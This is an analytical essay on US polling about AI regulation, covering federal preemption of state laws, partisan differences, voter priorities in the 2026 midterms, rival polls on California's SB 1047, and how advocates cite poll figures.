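YouGov's question is the best guide to what people think before they hear any arguments. The public leans against preemption, though many people have no view. Opposition's lead grew from two points in November to nine in spring, but the second survey was small enough that chance could explain most of the increase.

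TechNet's 71% measures something different, because TechNet asked respondents to choose between "a single national development policy" and 50 states "mandating their own" without telling them that a national policy would stop states from acting. Someone who wants a national minimum that states can add to would probably choose the national policy. When Demand Progress offered that minimum as an option, 53% chose it and 34% chose a single standard that states can't exceed. By that point in the poll, the number of respondents had fallen from 2,257 to 1,529 and Demand Progress had described preemption as a Republican plan in earlier questions, so these figures are less reliable than the poll's opening ones. But TechNet also found support for a state role, with 70% of its respondents agreeing with a statement that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns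 related to their own residents".

TechNet also overstates one result. It reports in its summary that 68% think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a city or state to set. After respondents answered several more questions, most of which included reasons for a national standard, support for a single policy rose only from 71% to 75%.

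Opponents of preemption have used loaded wording too. In the Common Sense Media poll, 59% opposed the ten-year ban when asked about it directly, but 81% agreed with a statement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

### What AIPI's 70% means

The AI Policy Institute gave voters three options. Sixteen per cent said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 20% said states should be allowed to set their own regulations, and 50% said states should be allowed to regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation". The institute adds the last two groups together and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But one could equally add the 50% to the 16% and conclude that 66% chose an option that may let Washington override the states.

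Both sums are correct, and it isn't clear from the wording which is more informative. The word "until" suggests that state authority would end once Congress acts, but leaves unclear whether a weak federal law would be enough or whether states could still go further than the federal rules. Respondents who wanted a federal minimum with stricter state laws on top had no matching option, and could have picked either of the two that AIPI combines. The 70% is sound evidence that voters don't want to block the states while there is no federal law. Neither figure is good evidence of whether they would defend state laws against a federal one or give them up.

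Other polls suggest most people want both levels of government involved, with Washington in the lead. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both the federal government and the states to regulate AI. Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

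In two Fox News polls, more voters gave responsibility for overseeing AI to the federal government than to the states. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when voters had to name one overseer, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Congress and the president were separate options, but together they had 35%, more than either the states or the industry. When Fox News let voters rate each separately in May 2026, 54% gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. Voters who gave companies responsibility did not necessarily want them to write their own rules, since people can also hold a company responsible by regulating it.

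The polls are a poor match for the narrower bargain Congress considered in 2026. The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years in exchange for federal rules on catastrophic risks. Most preemption questions covered all state AI regulation and included nothing in return. Demand Progress came closest, asking about a federal standard that included transparency requirements for major AI companies. Even then, 56% wanted states to be able to add their own rules, while 31% thought it would make sense to stop them.

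## Do the parties disagree, and how do advocates and officials use the numbers?

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. In Pew Research Center's 2021 and 2023 surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed. Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean toward. Republican concern had fallen nine points since 2023, while Democratic concern had risen.

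Pew Research Center repeated the question in June 2026, but its article on the results covered differences by age, not party. Other 2026 polls suggest Democrats are now the more worried party. In June, the AI Policy Institute found that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In an Axios-Harris poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. In AP-NORC's September poll, Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast.

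The partisan gap in trust has also reversed. The table combines results from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults.

| View | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
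| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center) | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |
| Confidence in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers) | 56% | 44% | 45% | 56% |

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden between the earlier and later surveys, and people generally trust the government more when their own party runs it. That probably explains most of the first row. The other two rows are harder to explain this way, but Trump has resisted slowing AI down, and Democrats may now associate the technology with him. Neither survey tested these explanations. Rutgers used an opt-in sample, but Pew found a shift in the same direction using a random panel, so the reversal is probably real.

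When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, majorities of both parties chose strict regulation (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans).

### Where the parties agree and where they split

AIPI describes the party differences in its June 2026 survey as "negligible". On its four main safety items, Democrats and Republicans were one to five points apart:

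| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can control it | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |

These gaps are too small for the survey to measure. The survey included about 339 Republicans. For a result near 85%, a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 339), or ±3.8 points. AIPI's reported margin is about 1.36 times that of a simple random sample, so the margin for Republicans is about ±5.2 points. If the number of Democrats was similar, the margin on the difference between the parties is √(5.2² + 5.2²), or about 7 points.

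All four gaps fall within that margin, so they aren't evidence of a party difference, but they don't show that the difference is negligible either. A five-point gap is compatible with a true Democratic lead of 12 points or a small Republican lead.

The survey's widest partisan gap was on export controls, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported. That 11-point gap slightly exceeds the margin of error for comparing the parties, which is about 10 points. But AIPI compared them on 15 measures, and about one comparison in 20 would exceed its margin by chance even if the parties didn't differ, so one such gap among 15 isn't surprising.

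AIPI also overstates Republican support when it claims in a chart title that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. In the same survey, only 61% of Republicans preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, and 49% supported coordinating with other countries.

Polls with random samples find party gaps on regulation, but majorities of both parties usually take the same side. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from a consumer advocacy group, collects several examples. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In a Pew report from the same year, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

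The parties disagree more about working with other countries. In Fox News' May 2026 poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). AIPI found a gap of only six points on coordination with allies. Fox offered acting independently as the alternative, which may appeal to Republicans more than simply opposing cooperation does.

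Data centres also divide the parties. In an August 2026 University of Massachusetts survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building one in their community, as its pollsters report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The split is much sharper in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five AI topics. The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

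### How much do voters care?

When people have to rank issues, AI comes near the bottom. Jain reports that 6% of registered voters put it among their top two issues in The Argument's spring 2026 poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. That poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The result is especially credible because the sponsor had good reason to hope for a higher ranking.

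In polls around the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, few voters named AI or AI data centres as their top concern. In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI ranked last in his firm's survey of what drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

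When people rate AI by itself, it looks much more important than when they rank it against other issues. In May, 77% of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters. The results differ because a voter can rate ten issues as major factors but name only one as the most important. Rankings are therefore a better guide to whether AI decides votes, while ratings better show whether voters would welcome action on it.

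Toscano and Stone of the Institute for Family Studies argue, based on an experiment, that a politician's position on AI does affect votes. They asked each respondent whether a candidate's position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. They randomly varied the candidate's party, Democratic or Republican, and position. The candidate supported either making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres.

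Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who supported liability. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions. Toscano and Stone call the results "genuine causal estimates" but advise taking what people say about changing their votes "with a grain of salt".

That caution is right, because respondents knew only the candidate's party and one position. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, so the experiment measures which positions people like, but it can't show whether AI would matter more to voters than inflation or immigration in a real election.

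### What the midterms showed

Local ballots provide the strongest evidence that people will vote on anything connected to AI. Mills reports that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

But many of these voters may not have had AI risk in mind. When the Massachusetts pollsters asked people why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned environmental harm and 15% their quality of life. AIPI did find some connection between opposition to data centres and AI rules. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it came with guardrails. Those guardrails included job protections such as worker retraining, so safety alone may not explain the drop.

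It is even less clear whether data centres changed the results for Congress, where Democrats won both chambers. CBS News says that opposition to them "benefited Democratic candidates" because most opponents voted Democratic. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres, so most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue hadn't changed any votes. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and those who did still voted mainly for Republicans. CBS News's broader summary of the exit polls (2026) says that economic issues hurt Republicans.

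Reason argues that anger about data centres feeds anger about prices, because voters' main worry is electricity bills. That could mean the rankings understate the importance of data centres, though the vote would then have been about household costs. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The Massachusetts pollsters write that Republicans' links with the AI industry "may have contributed" to their losses, which is more cautious than their headline.

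Newsweek claims that lawmakers who most favoured AI were the most likely to lose, noting that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans had booster scores. This means little unless we know how many winning House Republicans also had booster scores. Newsweek also reports two of five defeated senators as 60%, not 40%.

Before the election, few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to a September AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power publicised a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The exit poll covered only battleground voters and one part of AI policy, so it doesn't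 show that Democrats had gained a similar lead on AI as a whole.

### The rival polls on SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to write safety plans for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The state's attorney general could have sued a company if its model caused serious harm and the company had broken its plan or fallen short of industry best practice.

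Both supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 used polls. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll against the bill, reported in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The bill's co-sponsors commissioned their own polls, including a national one reported in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). AIPI ran four polls, and The American Prospect describes how the results competed for attention.

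| Poll, 2024 | Who answered | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, May | California voters | 77% | – |
| AI Policy Institute, July | California voters | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | California voters | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August 9–12 | California likely voters | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | California voters | 70% | – |
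| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, September 13–14 | California likely voters | 62% | 25% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | Registered voters nationwide | 80% | – |

The Chamber's poll is the clear outlier because of its wording. The Chamber told respondents that small startups could have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not following "orders from state bureaucrats" and that companies might leave California. It gave no argument for the bill. The question also misled people about whom the bill would affect, since few small startups could have spent $100 million training a model. In the previous question, the Chamber had told respondents that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state.

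The Chamber got the poll into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full results. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the question "over the top" and a "manipulative push poll". Strictly, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey. This was a real survey of 1,005 people, but Wiener was right that the question was heavily biased. The 28% figure reflects how people react to the opponents' account of the bill and is weak evidence about support for the bill itself.

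The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) used fairer wording in its *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024). The question mentioned both catastrophic misuse of AI and the worry that such laws would hit small and open-source developers hardest. Republicans supported the bill by 44% to 33%. AIPI was less careful in its press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, which says that support was "even higher" among independents, at 51%, although that is eight points below the overall figure.

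In *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, the AI Policy Institute then used its early August poll to oppose Anthropic's amendments. In that poll, 65% supported the bill as written, but this doesn't by itself show that they opposed amending it, since someone can like both versions.

The best test was a September poll whose questions AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. Their main question described the bill's requirements, its new state board and the attorney general's powers, and gave each side's arguments. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 53% supported it.

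Support shrank in the poll's later questions. After more detailed arguments, 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents. When the question named prominent people and groups on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%. The bill's lead fell from 37 points to 15, which suggests that a real campaign could have weakened its support.

Economic Security Project Action's 80% figure is much less useful because it comes from voters across the country, most of whom had no reason to know about a California bill. The group used the figure to urge Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it on September 29.

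### From poll result to political claim

In its memo, Public Citizen warns lawmakers who side with the AI industry that they are "on the wrong side of public opinion". The Gallup and Pew results support its claim that voters in both parties want more regulation. Public Citizen also claims that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", but none of the polls in the memo supports that.

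The closest are an Ipsos poll in which 66% wanted AI development to slow down and a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. People can support a slowdown or a pause without opposing AI altogether. The memo also leaves out that most respondents in the first survey it cites, by Gallup, wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The memo says its polls cover the past decade, but the oldest dates from December 2021.

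The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled voters in the places that would decide control of Congress. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten competitive House districts and 3,969 in eight states, most of which had competitive Senate races. In each group, 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, AIPI's lobbying partner, said the results were "why we need AI legislation now".

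The polls support Beall's broader point that these voters want safeguards. But respondents were choosing between guardrails and no regulation at all, the weakest alternative, so the 81% doesn't show support for a particular bill. AIPI also combined the districts, which averaged 283 respondents each. The margin of error for a single district would be nearly ±8 points. The combined result was also close to the national one, since 78% of likely voters nationally gave the same answer in June.

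The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, made a similar case to Republicans before the midterms. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that 87% of respondents favoured letting the government block the release of AI models that pose a national security threat. Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, told the magazine that Republicans want the government to step in when a technology harms their families and communities. Other polls support him, finding Republican majorities for safety rules. The 87% figure adds little because the question assumes the threat, while the political dispute is largely about who decides whether a model is dangerous.

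Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies has also appealed to Trump on behalf of his voters, arguing in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that they would embrace an AI policy only if it took account of families, religious Americans and workers. His institute's November 2025 poll gives him some support on preemption, which 43% of Trump voters opposed and 25% supported. But opposition fell short of a majority, and about a third had no view.

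Other advocates have used polls to target individual members of Congress. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) publicised a poll in Representative Jay Obernolte's California district in May. The group's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) added Representative Lori Trahan's Massachusetts district in June.

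The group claimed that wide majorities opposed the two members' efforts to "weaken" protection against catastrophic AI risks. Whether their bill would do so was disputed, since it also imposed federal duties on large developers. Trahan could learn little about her constituents' views on that trade-off from a majority against weakening protections. Her later version left stronger state laws in place, but the timing alone is not evidence that the poll changed her mind.

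State officials have also cited polls to argue against preemption. A New York State Senate text associated with Senator Kristen Gonzalez criticises Congress for considering preemption and links to AIPI and Pew polling on AI regulation. Public support for regulation is relevant to that argument, but doesn't by itself show that people want states to do the regulating.

Companies also use polls to justify their political spending. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, and cited "recent polling" in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The figure is accurate, but it came from a Quinnipiac poll taken ten months earlier, in April 2025. The share had risen when Quinnipiac next reported it, so the poll's age does not undermine the company's point. But the poll covered regulation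 only in general terms, while Public First Action also supports specific policies such as export controls on AI chips.

When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it cited no poll and said it wanted to raise the "salience" of AI policy (Anthropic, 2026). That goal fits the polling better, because most people already supported regulation but few treated it as a priority.

Opponents of regulation more often argue that the public has been misled. In November 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, pointed to polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Fortune (2025) reports that he presented this as evidence that "propaganda money" from philanthropists had turned Americans against AI. The comparison can't show that, because the two countries also differ in their media, economies and politics, any of which could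 affect the answers. To test Sacks's claim, a researcher would need to show that seeing more of the philanthropists' campaigns made people more negative about AI.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, had a better argument against a poll by Blue Rose Research. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF pointed out that the last slide of Blue Rose's report identifies which messages about AI most increase "support for Democrats". That is a good reason to check the poll's wording and choice of questions closely. But ITIF goes too far in saying that readers should interpret everything in the report in light of that slide, because a neutrally worded question would still measure opinion, whatever its sponsor hoped to do with the answer.
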